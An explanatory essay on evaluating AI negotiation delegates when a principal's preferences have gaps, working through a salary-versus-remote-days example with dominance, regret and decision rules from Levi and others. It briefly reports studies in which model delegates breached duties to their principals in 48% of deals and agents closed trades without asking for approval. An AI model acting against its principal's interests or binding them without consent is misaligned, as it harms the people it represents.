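# Unasked and unsettled preferences in the evaluation of AI delegates

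## Scoring a delegate when the principal's preferences have gaps

An AI delegate is a software agent that negotiates for a person, known in the law of agency as the principal, and can bind that person to a deal. Delegation goes further than advice. In the negotiation games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players with an AI advisor or coach reviewed its recommendations and drafted their own offers, while the AI delegate generated a move and carried it out.

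Delegates have already traded real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them in an office marketplace. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their principals for approval first, though Anthropic added that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. Delegates may also come to negotiate pay. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report from October 2026, Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers negotiate for clients, and getting better salary offers is one of the uses it has in mind.

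Counting closed deals does not show whether a delegate served its principal well. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 language models in simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The models breached at least one duty to the principal in 48% of the agreements they reached. Each simulated principal came with a limit, the worst terms the principal would accept. A scripted agent that always took the first offer ended up with terms worse than that limit in 99% of scenarios. Liu could not have counted those cases without the limits.

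A limit separates acceptable deals from unacceptable ones, but to judge which of two acceptable deals is better, the evaluator needs to know more about what the principal wants. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, treats the central question about such agents as whether they advance their principals' economic interests. Money measures most of that interest for a firm that buys parts, but a person weighing pay against days at home has no common unit for the two until she decides how much pay a day at home is worth to her.

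### One job, two terms

Suppose a principal sends a delegate to negotiate a job for her. The open terms are the salary and the number of days a week she may work from home. A deal is written as a pair of numbers, so (100, 1) means a salary of 100,000 and one day a week at home.

A utility function is a rule that gives each deal a number, higher for deals the principal prefers. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, score AI delegates with such rules: in each of their seven negotiation games, a user's private information defines one function that turns the outcome into a payout. For the principal with the job, let the rule be

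utility = salary in thousands + *w* × days at home.

The weight *w* is what one more day at home is worth to her, in thousands of salary. If *w* is 4, an extra day makes up for a pay cut of 4,000. The formula is simplified, because it makes the fourth day at home worth as much as the first, but it is enough to show the problem.

When *w* is known, we can score a delegate by comparing the utility of the deal it accepted with that of the best available deal. At *w* = 3, the deal (100, 1) has utility 103 and the deal (90, 3) has utility 99, so a delegate that accepts the second leaves the principal worse off by 4. At *w* = 8, the utilities are 108 and 114, so accepting the first leaves her worse off by 6.

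She has not given a value for *w*, though. She has said that she would readily give up 2,000 for another day at home, and that no extra day could be worth more than 10,000 to her. Her statements therefore put *w* between 2 and 10 but don't narrow it further. An evaluator who does not want to guess can score the deal under every value in that range. The evaluation set is the set of utility functions an evaluator uses to score the delegate's deal. Here it has one function for each value of *w* from 2 to 10.

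### Why statements rarely fix one function

Researchers who study preference elicitation, which means drawing out people's preferences by questioning them, treat a range that wide as the ordinary case, though it may look like carelessness by the principal or her delegate. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) gives several reasons why a software agent may fail to get an exact utility function from its user. The function is hard to communicate when deals have many terms, working out the exact value of even a single good can be difficult, and the user may be uncomfortable naming values as precisely as the software requires. The principal with the job could run into all of these problems. To put a figure on a day at home, she might have to think through train fares, childcare and how well she works in her kitchen, and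 she might still balk at choosing between 6 and 6.5.

Simple preferences about each term do not add up to a ranking of whole deals. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (2014) discusses a software agent that accepts limits on cost and size, restrictions on colour and the user's preferences over single attributes. It points out that such preferences do not rank all the offers. The principal here prefers more pay and more days at home, but neither preference settles the choice between a deal with more pay and one with more days at home. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) notes that users' first numerical bounds are also usually too loose to support a satisfactory recommendation, so the system has to keep asking.

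Anthropic's experiments with real people ran into the same shortage. The interviews before Project Deal lasted less than ten minutes and, by Anthropic's own account, did not always bring out much detail. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. In Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026), employees traded books through Claude agents and also ranked ten books, so that the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's. After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and perhaps it is. The company attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to agents' lack of information about their participants, and less to the way they traded.

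### What a range of weights can settle

Suppose the employer would agree to any of three deals: A (100, 1), B (90, 3) and C (88, 3). The table gives each deal's utility at both ends of the range and at one point in between.

| Deal | Salary (thousands) | Days at home | Utility at *w* = 2 | Utility at *w* = 5 | Utility at *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 102 | 105 | 110 |
| B | 90 | 3 | 96 | 105 | 120 |
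| C | 88 | 3 | 94 | 103 | 118 |

B and C offer the same days at home and B pays 2,000 more, so B's utility is higher by 2 whatever the value of *w*. C is therefore a dominated deal, meaning that some available deal has higher utility under every utility function in the set. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe methods in which one option is "necessarily preferred" to another when it comes out ahead in every model that fits the person's statements. B is necessarily preferred to C in this sense. The evaluator can therefore tell, without knowing *w*, that a delegate has served her badly if it signs C when it could have had B.

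Deal A has utility 100 + *w* and deal B has utility 90 + 3*w*, so the two are equal at *w* = 5. The utility functions in the set rank A higher when *w* is below 5 and B higher when *w* is above 5. Two deals form an open pair when the utility functions in a set rank them in opposite ways.

Both A and B are undominated deals, because no single available deal beats either of them under every utility function in the set. A deal that loses to A at every low weight and to B at every high weight would still count as undominated if no single deal beat it at every weight. A dominated deal can also belong to an open pair. For example, the ranking of A and C reverses at *w* = 6, even though nobody has a reason to take C when B is available.

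Dominance shows that one deal is worse than another without showing how much a bad choice costs. Regret supplies that number. Under one utility function, regret is the utility lost by taking a deal instead of the best one available. Hyafil and Boutilier write it, for a decision *d* and a utility function *u*, as

R(*d*, *u*) = max u(*d′*) − u(*d*),

where *d′* runs over all the available decisions. With A, B and C available, the regret of A is zero as long as *w* is at most 5 and then climbs to 10 at *w* = 10. The regret of B starts at 6 when *w* = 2 and falls to zero at *w* = 5. For C it starts at 8, falls to 2 at *w* = 5 and stays there.

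One way to turn these figures into a single score is to take the worst of them, which Hyafil and Boutilier call the max regret. It is 10 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, so a cautious delegate that minimized it would choose B. C has a smaller max regret than A, even though C is dominated and A is not. An evaluator who graded by max regret would rank a delegate that signed C above one that signed A, while an evaluator who looked only for dominated deals would fault the delegate that signed C and pass the one that signed A.

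Regret also depends on what the other side would have accepted. If the employer would never have agreed to B, a delegate that returned with C has not passed up a better version of the same deal. Liu scripts the counterparty, so the best result a faithful agent could reach in each scenario is known. Outside a simulation, the evaluator would have to estimate that result.

### Two kinds of gap

Her statements leave a gap between A and B, and it could be there for either of two reasons.

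She may have an exact *w* that nobody has asked her for. Perhaps it is 7, and she would have picked B at once if anyone had shown her the two deals. We call this an unelicited gap, meaning a comparison the principal could settle if asked but hasn't yet been asked about.

Or she may have no exact *w*. She has considered the money and the days at home and answered every sensible question, but she still neither prefers one deal nor finds them equally good. This is an indeterminate gap, a comparison on which the principal has no preference and is not indifferent, even after adequate questioning. A single utility function cannot represent such a gap, because it gives each deal a number and any two numbers can be compared. The standard theory of expected utility assumes that a person can always rank two options or call them equal. Cailloux and Destercke recall that the theory's founders, John von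 Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had doubts about that assumption.

Indifference differs from both kinds of gap. A principal who is indifferent between A and B has compared them and found them equally good, so any rise in B's salary, however small, would make her choose B. If the gap is unelicited, she may turn out to be indifferent or to prefer one of the deals. With an indeterminate gap, she is not indifferent, and she may still not prefer B after it is made slightly better.

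Cailloux and Destercke describe the contrast as one between absence of knowledge and knowledge of absence. An evaluator's records can look identical in the two cases. The file holds the same two remarks, about 2,000 and about 10,000, and the evaluator can write down the same range for *w*, even though the range means something different in each case. A fuller record does not always help. For example, each participant in Project Swap ranked ten books, which put all 45 pairs in order, including any pair on which the participant had no preference.

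So which kind of gap is it, and should the answer change the delegate's score?

Which weights belong in the evaluation set depends first on whether the gap is unelicited or indeterminate. Suppose it is unelicited, and someone asks the principal whether she would rather have A or B. If she says B, every weight below 5 drops out of the set, and B has no regret under any function that remains. If she says A, the weights above 5 drop out, and A has no regret. Either answer reduces the smallest available max regret from 6 to zero. *RIGA* (2023) explains that, in this kind of step-by-step questioning, a max regret of zero guarantees that the choice is the best one by her own preferences. An evaluator might then think that the wide range was only a stopgap and that the right thing to do was to ask. If the gap is indeterminate, the same question gets no such answer, and the range stays as it was.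 The evaluator then has to decide whether to keep all the weights from 2 to 10 permanently, as a description of her preferences, or whether another set would describe them better.

Whether the principal's preference is unasked or unsettled also affects the penalty. An agent that only advises could give her A and B as a shortlist. A delegate with authority to sign has to choose one or walk away from both, and whichever it signs, some function in the set ranks the other higher. Suppose it signs A. If her weight was 7 all along, she has a deal worth 107 to her when she could have had one worth 111, and the delegate might have found that out by asking one question. If she has no exact weight, there is no single figure for her loss. Regret ranges from zero at one end of the set to 10 at the other, and neither number measures her loss, but the delegate has still settled a question for her that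 she had not settled herself.

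## Two meanings of a set of utility functions

The range of weights from 2 to 10 can represent either guesses at one true weight or several weights, any of which the principal may properly use.

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1985) distinguished two meanings of this kind, mainly for beliefs. Strict Bayesians, as he calls them, hold that a rational person is committed to a single probability function whenever she works out what to do. She may be unable to report it exactly, and an outsider who studies her bets may only be able to narrow it down to a set of functions that fit the evidence. Levi calls this the "black box" construal, after a metaphor of the statistician I. J. Good. The box holds one function, and each member of the set is a hypothesis about which function that is.

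Levi favours the "permissibility" construal. On this view, a person's state of belief may permit several probability functions, each of which she may properly use to calculate expected utilities. Only the whole set describes what she believes. She need not have any special insight into her own mind, since she can misreport a set as easily as a number. Levi calls her probabilities imprecise if there is a single function that nobody can specify exactly, and indeterminate if several are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses "imprecise" for both.

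Indeterminacy in this sense is not a failing. Levi thinks it can come from a "very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant a number, and that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes do without one.

### From beliefs to values

Levi treats values in the same way, representing what a person wants by a set of permissible utility functions. Strict Bayesians require the functions in the set to differ only in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Levi also allows sets whose functions rank outcomes differently. A person "categorically" prefers one outcome to another when it ranks higher under every permissible utility function. The principal with the job categorically prefers B to C but has no categorical preference between A and B.

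An unelicited gap therefore calls for a black-box set, and an indeterminate gap calls for a set of permissible functions. The economist Amartya Sen similarly distinguished tentative from assertive incompleteness.

Levi also mentions an intermediate position, in which someone declines to say that there is any fact about which function is right but still reasons as if exactly one were. He sets this view aside because it leads to the same decisions as the ordinary black box. An evaluator could easily slip into it by admitting that the principal may have no exact *w* and then scoring her delegate as though she had one.

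### Why one reading does not reduce to the other

When someone says she has no definite probability for an event, a strict Bayesian can reply that she has one but doesn't know it. Levi calls this reduction "illegitimate". It assumes the point in dispute, and it also changes which choices count as rational, as he shows with a problem from Daniel Ellsberg.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone will draw one at random. A person first chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. She then chooses, separately, between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people pick red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, the two bets with known odds.

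No single probability function makes both of these choices strictly better, because preferring red to black requires her to think black less likely than red, while preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires her to think it more likely. So if she has a single probability function, and it does not make red and black equally likely, one of her choices was a mistake. On the permissibility construal, she may use any function that gives red a probability of one third and black anything from zero to two thirds. The bet on red is better under some of these functions, and the bet on black or yellow is better under others. Levi sees no obligation to use the same function in two separate decisions.

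According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele points out that this defence works only if the beliefs are really indeterminate. The encyclopedia also reports that some experiments suggest the pattern is rarer than people usually suppose, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it by a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has some advantage. If they are right, Ellsberg's urn is weak evidence that anyone's beliefs are indeterminate, although the two construals would still permit different choices.

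Levi says that a parallel argument holds for utilities. Suppose the principal chooses A over B in one negotiation, which fits only weights up to 5, and in another gives up 7,000 of salary for one extra day at home, which fits only weights of 7 or more. If she has an exact weight, at least one choice was wrong. If every weight from 2 to 10 is permissible, neither choice has to be an error. Whether her delegate may switch weights between deals is a separate question about consistency across decisions.

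Levi's other demonstration is a reply to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had suggested that the sets of probabilities in his own theory were the same as Levi's. We can apply Levi's numbers to a job search. The principal would rather accept an offer in hand than turn it down and end up with either her dream job or no job. The dream job has utility 1 and no job has utility 0. We can explain her preference by supposing that the offer is worth 0.5 to her and she gives the dream job a 40% chance, or that the offer is worth 0.3 and she gives the dream job a 20% chance.

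If we call both probabilities and both utilities permissible, rather than treating them as hypotheses, she may combine the 40% chance with the value of 0.3. The gamble then has the higher expected utility, which contradicts the preference we started from. A list of hypotheses can contain the two original pairs without this mixed pair, so relabelling its members as permissible can change what the list implies.

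The two construals also differ on whether the set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Levi sees no reason to require this of a black-box set but thinks a set of permissible functions should satisfy it. Suppose the principal once wrote down the weight she gives a day, but the figure is smudged and could be a 2 or a 10. The black-box set then contains only those two weights, since 6 isn't a possible reading. If instead she may properly value a day at either 2 or 10, Levi would also permit every weight in between, so the set would be the whole range from 2 to 10, which is convex.

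### Incomparability with nothing left to ask

Other fields draw the same distinction, mostly for practical reasons. Cailloux and Destercke explain that multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices among options that people judge on several scales, has a family of methods for each side of the distinction.

Robust methods, the source of the phrase "necessarily preferred", allow only conclusions that the person's statements guarantee. In one example, each option has a score on three criteria, and the analyst knows only that the person prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). The analyst also assumes that a score shared by two options doesn't affect which one the person prefers. The person must then prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), because only the shared first score has changed. The analyst can't infer a preference between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), so the method treats them as incomparable. With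 enough further statements, the analyst could in principle find the one ranking that fits the person, and the two options would no longer be incomparable.

Outranking methods can leave two options incomparable even when the analyst has fixed every parameter. Cailloux and Destercke illustrate this with a simplified version of ELECTRE III. One option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria, unless it falls short by 2 or more on any of them. For example, the options (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) might be scored on pay, days at home and holidays. The option (1, 1, 0) is better on pay and days at home, but its shortfall of 2 on holidays vetoes it. The option (0, 0, 2) is better only on holidays, which isn't enough. Neither counts as at least as good as the other, and since every parameter is already fixed, no further information about the parameters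 could change that.

This does not by itself prove that a person lacks a preference. The veto threshold is part of the model, and an analyst who chose it badly could classify two options as incomparable even though the person would rank them without hesitation.

The same information can also mean different things under the two readings. Suppose an evaluator learns that, of three deals, the principal ranks none above A. Cailloux and Destercke point out that if she has a complete ranking without ties, she prefers A to both of the others. If her preferences are incomplete, the evaluator learns only that she does not prefer either of the others to A. With A and B, the black-box evaluator could rule out every weight above 5, but an evaluator who reads the set as permissible functions would have no reason to rule out any.

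Research on preference aggregation, which combines several people's rankings into a group result, has notation for this distinction. In *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues let a person rank two outcomes, call them tied or mark them as incomparable, written A ∼ B. A fast, expensive laptop and a slow, cheap one might be incomparable. They write A ? B when nobody yet knows how the person relates the two, so the question mark can later be replaced by any of the other relations, including ∼. An evaluator who hasn't asked the principal about A and B therefore can't rule out that the principal's preference between them is indeterminate, and might need a list of hypotheses in which some entries are themselves sets of utility functions.

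The notation also affects when to stop asking. Pini and colleagues call an outcome a possible winner if it is unbeaten under at least one way of filling in the question marks, and a necessary winner if it is unbeaten under all of them. Questioning can end when the possible and necessary winners are the same. If one principal has said nothing about A and B, both deals are possible winners and neither is a necessary one. If she then says she prefers B, only B is left. If she says they are incomparable, both become necessary winners, and there is nothing more to ask about them.

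Later work in the same field does not always distinguish the two meanings. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, let voters submit partial rankings because full rankings can be impractical and because some voters cannot compare some alternatives. They then consider every way of extending the partial rankings to complete ones, since the voting rules they study take complete rankings as input. This treats a principal who says that A and B are incomparable the same as one who has not answered. A wins in one extension and B in the other, so neither is a necessary winner, and a procedure that questioned her until there was one would never stop. *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* makes the distinction explicit and sets out to combine "bona fide incomplete preferences", where the preferences themselves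 have gaps and not just our information about them.

The most general terms for this distinction come from statistics. In *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, Couso and Dubois (2014) call a set epistemic when it contains the possible values of something that has just one value, such as an interval for a president's birth date. The set depends on who is guessing and is likely to change as they learn more. An ontic set is itself the thing described. For example, the languages a person speaks form an ontic set, and no single one of them is the correct value.

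The same data can support different statistics under the two readings. Suppose an evaluator has a range of weights for each of 100 principals, and a weight above 5 means the principal prefers B to A. The whole range lies above 5 for 30 principals, lies below 5 for 20, and straddles 5 for 50. If the ranges are ontic, exactly 30 principals prefer B to A, and 50 have no preference. If they are epistemic, the evaluator can say only that between 30 and 80 prefer B, because any of the 50 might have a true weight above 5.

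The choice of reading doesn't always matter. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, notes that the two readings give the same results in some analyses of interval data. They also give the same result for dominated deals in our case, since signing C instead of B is a mistake whether the principal has one weight or many.

### Three rules for choosing from the set

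After removing the dominated deals, we need a rule for choosing among the rest. Three rules are common, and adding one compromise deal is enough to make them give different answers. Suppose the employer offers A, B and a new deal M (94.5, 2), with a salary of 94,500 and two days at home. M is halfway between A and B, except that its salary is 500 lower.

Maximality compares deals in pairs and accepts any deal that no single rival beats under every function in the set, so it accepts exactly the undominated deals. Cailloux and Destercke trace the idea to the early 1960s and say Peter Walley championed it. M has utility 94.5 + 2*w*, so A beats M only when *w* is below 5.5, and B beats M only when *w* is above 4.5. Neither beats M at every weight from 2 to 10, so maximality accepts M, as well as A and B.

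Levi's rule, E-admissibility, accepts a deal only if at least one permissible function ranks it best of all the deals on offer. In Levi's full version, a function can combine beliefs and values, but the terms of these deals are certain, so only the values matter. A is still best at weights below 5, and B at weights above 5. M needs a weight above 5.5 to beat A and below 4.5 to beat B, and no weight does both. M is therefore not E-admissible, even though neither A nor B is categorically preferred to it.

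Minimax regret picks the deal with the smallest max regret.

| Deal | Utility | Regret at *w* = 2 | Regret at *w* = 5 | Regret at *w* = 10 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100, 1) | 100 + *w* | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B (90, 3) | 90 + 3*w* | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| M (94.5, 2) | 94.5 + 2*w* | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

M has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule selects M, the only one of the three deals that Levi's rule rejects. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares maximality and E-admissibility with several other criteria, also using a simple numerical example to show how they differ.

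If A and B were the only deals on offer, maximality and E-admissibility would agree. If one deal doesn't beat the other at every weight, the other must rank first, or tie for first, at some weight. The two rules can disagree only when there are three or more deals, as there nearly always are in a negotiation.

Unlike the other two rules, minimax regret also depends on the choice of unit. The table measures regret in thousands of salary, but we could measure it in days at home by dividing each utility function by its own *w*. Each function would still rank the deals in the same order, so Levi would count the new functions as equivalent to the old ones. But the maximum regret becomes 1 day for A, 1.75 days for M and 3 days for B, so the rule now picks A instead of M. Salary is a natural unit when an employer is paying, but M's first place depends on that choice.

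### Is M a good deal?

Suppose the principal has an exact weight, the delegate cannot reach her, and the offers expire at noon. If the delegate signs M, she loses the equivalent of at most 5,500 in salary compared with the best deal. With B she could lose as much as 6,000, and with A as much as 10,000. These are limits on a real loss, because one of the weights in the range is hers. M is a sensible hedge for a delegate that has no idea where in the range her weight lies and wants to avoid a large loss, though its advantage over B is small.

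The case for M weakens if the delegate can say how likely the different weights are. Averaging over the members of a set makes sense when they are hypotheses about one hidden function, and Levi notes that Good was willing to average probabilities this way. Here the expected utility of a deal depends only on the average weight. If all the weights from 2 to 10 are equally likely, the average is 6, and the expected utilities are 106 for A, 106.5 for M and 108 for B. M cannot come first at any other average either, because it isn't best at any single weight.

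Tossing a fair coin between A and B would also do better than M on average. The expected salary is 95,000 and the expected number of days is two, which beats M by 500 at every weight. But the coin does not protect her as M does, because once it has landed she has either A or B, and a possible loss of 10,000 or 6,000. So M suits a delegate that cares more about the loss she might end up with than about the average loss.

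Now suppose she has no exact weight. Then 5.5 is no longer a limit on a real loss, so the argument for M needs a different justification.

Levi (2000), in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities*, describes three camps in this dispute, again for probabilities. Quasi-Bayesians, with whom he sides, let a person's probabilities be indeterminate but accept an option only if it is best under some probability function. Maximalists also accept some options that are best under none. Maximiners, who choose the option with the best worst-case expectation, sometimes require an option that maximalists merely accept. Minimax regret is a different rule from maximin, but when it requires M, it also requires an option that maximalists merely accept.

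A follower of Levi can object that M is not the best deal under any of the many ways in which the principal may properly value these deals. Any weight she used to explain choosing M would instead support choosing A or B. A maximalist can answer that the principal prefers neither A nor B to M, so she cannot name a deal she would rather have had. The two sides disagree about whether a justified choice must be best under some complete valuation, or whether it is enough that she prefers no alternative to it, given her incomplete preferences.

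A defender of M might also think of her as a committee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reading of sets of probabilities, in which each function is one member's opinion, and Levi himself compared a conflicted person to a divided group. Committees often settle on something that is nobody's first choice because it leaves no member with a serious complaint. Levi can reply by appealing to convexity. If a compromise between weights of 2 and 10 is a weight between them, the set already contains every compromise, and at each of them A or B still beats M. The defender would have to say that compromising between deals is different from compromising between values. That may be right, but then E-admissibility is the wrong test for compromises between deals.

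A delegate following Levi's rule need not stop at A and B. Schervish et al. note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory* that Levi's theory is lexicographic, with E-admissibility applied first and other considerations then able to narrow the choice. The delegate could next apply minimax regret, which would lead it to sign B.

The rules also disagree about deals other than M. When A and B are also on offer, any deal with two days at home is undominated if the salary is at least 92,000, but it is best at some weight only if the salary is at least 95,000. Under minimax regret, it ranks above both A and B once the salary passes 94,000. If a delegate returns with two days at home and 93,000, an evaluator who uses maximality will pass the deal, and one who uses either of the other rules will mark it down.

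## Whether a person can have no preference to report

Suppose someone now questions the principal patiently about pay and days at home. She is sure she would give up 4,000 for an extra day, and sure she would not give up more than 7,000. For amounts in between, she still has no answer after thinking about train fares, childcare and her kitchen. The range of weights from 4 to 7 now seems to describe her preferences, not just the evaluator's ignorance of them. Some philosophers and economists would deny this, because they think a rational person always has a complete ranking, even if she sincerely reports that she doesn't.

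Whether a person can have no preference depends partly on what "preference" means. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, notes that economists usually equate preferences with actual choices, while other writers mean hypothetical choices or the mental states behind them. If a preference is just a choice, the principal has one between A and B as soon as she picks either. But she might pick A only because the offers expire at noon. An evaluator who wants to know what a deal is worth to her has to use "preference" to mean a state of mind, and in that sense it is at least possible for her to have none between A and B.

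### Not yet ranked, or not rankable

Sen calls a person's incompleteness tentative if she has not ranked two options yet but might do so with more thought or information, and assertive if she maintains that there is no ranking of them to find. A principal who says "I haven't looked at those two" has left a tentative gap between A and B, and one who says "I've looked, and there's no answer" has left an assertive one. The principal who says there's no answer can be wrong. Someone who declares after ten minutes that two jobs are beyond comparison may know the next morning which she wants. So an assertive report is good evidence of an indeterminate gap, but not proof of one.

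Sen also gives two sources of incompleteness, limited information and unresolved conflict between values. The principal may not know what a season ticket will cost next year, or she may know everything relevant and still not know how to weigh afternoons with her children against savings for them. Limited information does not always leave a tentative gap, since the information can arrive too late to be of use. Nor does a conflict of values always leave an assertive one, since further thought sometimes resolves the conflict.

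*On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) models a person who can't yet compare two options. If she expects to know her preference by the time she must choose, she has a reason to postpone the choice and keep both options open. Otherwise, waiting gains her nothing, and she may find it unpleasant to face two options she can't compare. In the model, she would sometimes rather have only one of them on the menu.

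*The importance of incompleteness* (Sen, 2018) explores the need to allow for incomplete preferences in the theory of choice generally. Showing that anyone has such preferences is harder than allowing for them in the theory, and philosophers have mostly relied on one argument to show it.

### A raise that does not decide it

The argument starts with a choice that seems hard and then slightly improves one option. According to Raleigh, Ronald de Sousa first presented it in 1974, using the example of a woman who cannot choose between $1,000 and her virtue, and still cannot choose when the offer rises to $1,500. In the philosopher Ruth Chang's version, the choice is between a career in law and one in philosophy, and the lawyer's salary then rises by $1,000.

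For the principal, let A⁺ be the deal (101, 1), which is A with 1,000 more in salary. The small-improvement argument is as follows.

1. She does not prefer A to B, and she does not prefer B to A.
2. She prefers A⁺ to A.
3. She does not prefer A⁺ to B.
4. If she preferred A⁺ to A and were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A⁺ to B.
5. So she is not indifferent between A and B.
6. So she neither prefers one of them nor is indifferent between them.

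Her range of weights fits every step. A⁺ has utility 101 + *w* and B has utility 90 + 3*w*, so A⁺ is ahead when *w* is below 5.5 and B is ahead when it is above. Her range runs from 4 to 7, so A⁺ and B are still an open pair. The employer would have to raise the salary in A above 104,000 for A to beat B at every weight in her range, or cut it below 98,000 for A to lose at every weight. For a principal who was indifferent between A and B, any raise or cut would have been enough to decide between them.

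A range of permissible weights would therefore explain her three reports, but we chose the numbers to fit them, so she may not have such a range.

Raleigh objects that the argument assumes its fourth step without defending it. That step is a form of transitivity, the principle that preferences carry over from one comparison to the next. Standard decision theory assumes both transitivity and completeness, the principle that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The argument keeps transitivity and drops completeness, but someone could just as easily keep completeness, infer from the first step that the principal is indifferent between A and B, and conclude that transitivity fails.

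People sometimes defend transitivity with a "money pump" argument. A trader with circular preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, only poorer. Raleigh points out that these arguments assume completeness, so they don't help us choose between completeness and transitivity. Raleigh also cites a study by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in cases like these. Still, Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is closer to the ordinary idea of choosing rationally, and in 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

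The reversed argument doesn't help an evaluator who wants a single utility function either. If the principal is indifferent between A and B and also between A⁺ and B, a utility function must give all three deals the same number. But she prefers A⁺ to A, so A⁺ must get a higher number than A. If her three reports are true, no single utility function represents her preferences, whichever principle we give up.

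The remaining possibility is that the premises aren't all true. Gustafsson and Espinoza raised a separate objection, that the two main premises conflict and nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one of them removes the conflict. The objections that matter more for an evaluator offer another explanation of what the principal says.

### A ranking she cannot see

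The simplest rival explanation is that she has an exact weight and can't tell what it is. The table shows what this implies for her reports at four possible weights.

| *w* | Utility of A | Utility of A⁺ | Utility of B | What she would be wrong to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 104.5 | 105.5 | 103.5 | "I don't prefer A to B"; "I don't prefer A⁺ to B" |
| 5 | 105 | 106 | 105 | "I don't prefer A⁺ to B" |
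| 5.25 | 105.25 | 106.25 | 105.75 | "I don't prefer B to A"; "I don't prefer A⁺ to B" |
| 6 | 106 | 107 | 108 | "I don't prefer B to A" |

She is wrong about something in every row, and would be at any other weight. As Raleigh reports, Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all these judgments together, and should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare. On this view, the small-improvement argument still shows that the principal has misreported something, but not which report is false.

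An obvious objection is that she has thought about it for weeks, so it is unclear what she could still be missing. Later defenders of the view answer with epistemicism, a theory of vague words such as "bald". It holds that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and that nobody can find out what it is. There could likewise be an exact point at which one option becomes better than the other, which no amount of reflection would reveal. If so, people who believe in incomparable options have mistaken their ignorance of a ranking for the absence of one.

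Applying epistemicism to one person's preferences requires the strong assumption that some fact about the principal makes her weight 5.3 and not 5.2, even though she could never detect the difference. Epistemicists can fairly reply that their opponents also believe in exact points that nobody can find. An opponent who says that her weight is a range from 4 to 7 has to explain why the range stops at 7 and not at 7.1.

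If epistemicism is right, the evaluator faces an unusual black-box set, because further questions would not reveal how the principal ranks the options. The gap isn't unelicited, because she couldn't settle the comparison if asked. It isn't indeterminate either, because she has a preference or is indifferent. Her delegate's choice may go against her preference, but nobody could ever find out whether it does.

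### Vagueness in "better"

John Broome agrees that the trouble comes from vagueness, but his account doesn't require a hidden turning point. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, he considers pairs in which neither thing seems better and yet the two don't seem equally good, and argues that the word "better" is vague in such cases. Other comparisons are vague in the same way. For example, some colours are definitely redder than a given sample, some definitely are not, and others are borderline. Broome calls this "soft incommensurateness" and analyses it with supervaluation theory. On this theory, a vague property is a set of sharp ones, called its "sharpenings", each of which draws the line in a different place.

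We can treat each weight from 4 to 7 as one way of making "better for the principal" precise. It is then definitely true that A⁺ is better than A, because A⁺ is better at every weight. It is neither true nor false that A is better than B, because A is better at some weights and not at others. Oddly, it is definitely true that A is better than B, worse than B or exactly as good as B, because at each weight one of the three holds. But none of the three is definitely true by itself, because none holds at every weight.

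The small-improvement argument looks weaker on this view. If its premises are only that certain comparisons are not definitely true, the principal can accept them all, and the conclusion is that no ranking of A and B is definitely true, which Broome already believes. If the premises are instead that A is not better than B, that B is not better than A and that A⁺ is not better than B, they do not all hold at any weight, as the table shows. Espinoza makes the general point in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparisons produce.

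The set this view implies has no sharp boundaries. It clearly includes weights of 5 and 6 and clearly excludes 2 and 10, but there is no definite answer near 4 or 7. Writing "4 to 7" therefore makes the set look more exact than it is, and an evaluator should be wary of any verdict that would change if either end moved slightly.

On a mixed view, the open range has vague edges and a middle zone of definite incomparability. Broome has argued that this is impossible, using what he calls the collapsing principle. By this principle, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. For example, a salary of 103,900 with one day at home is close to the top of the open range. A defender of the mixed view would say that B is definitely not better than this deal, and that it is borderline whether the deal is better than B. But the principle then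 implies that the deal is better than B, so the case is not borderline.

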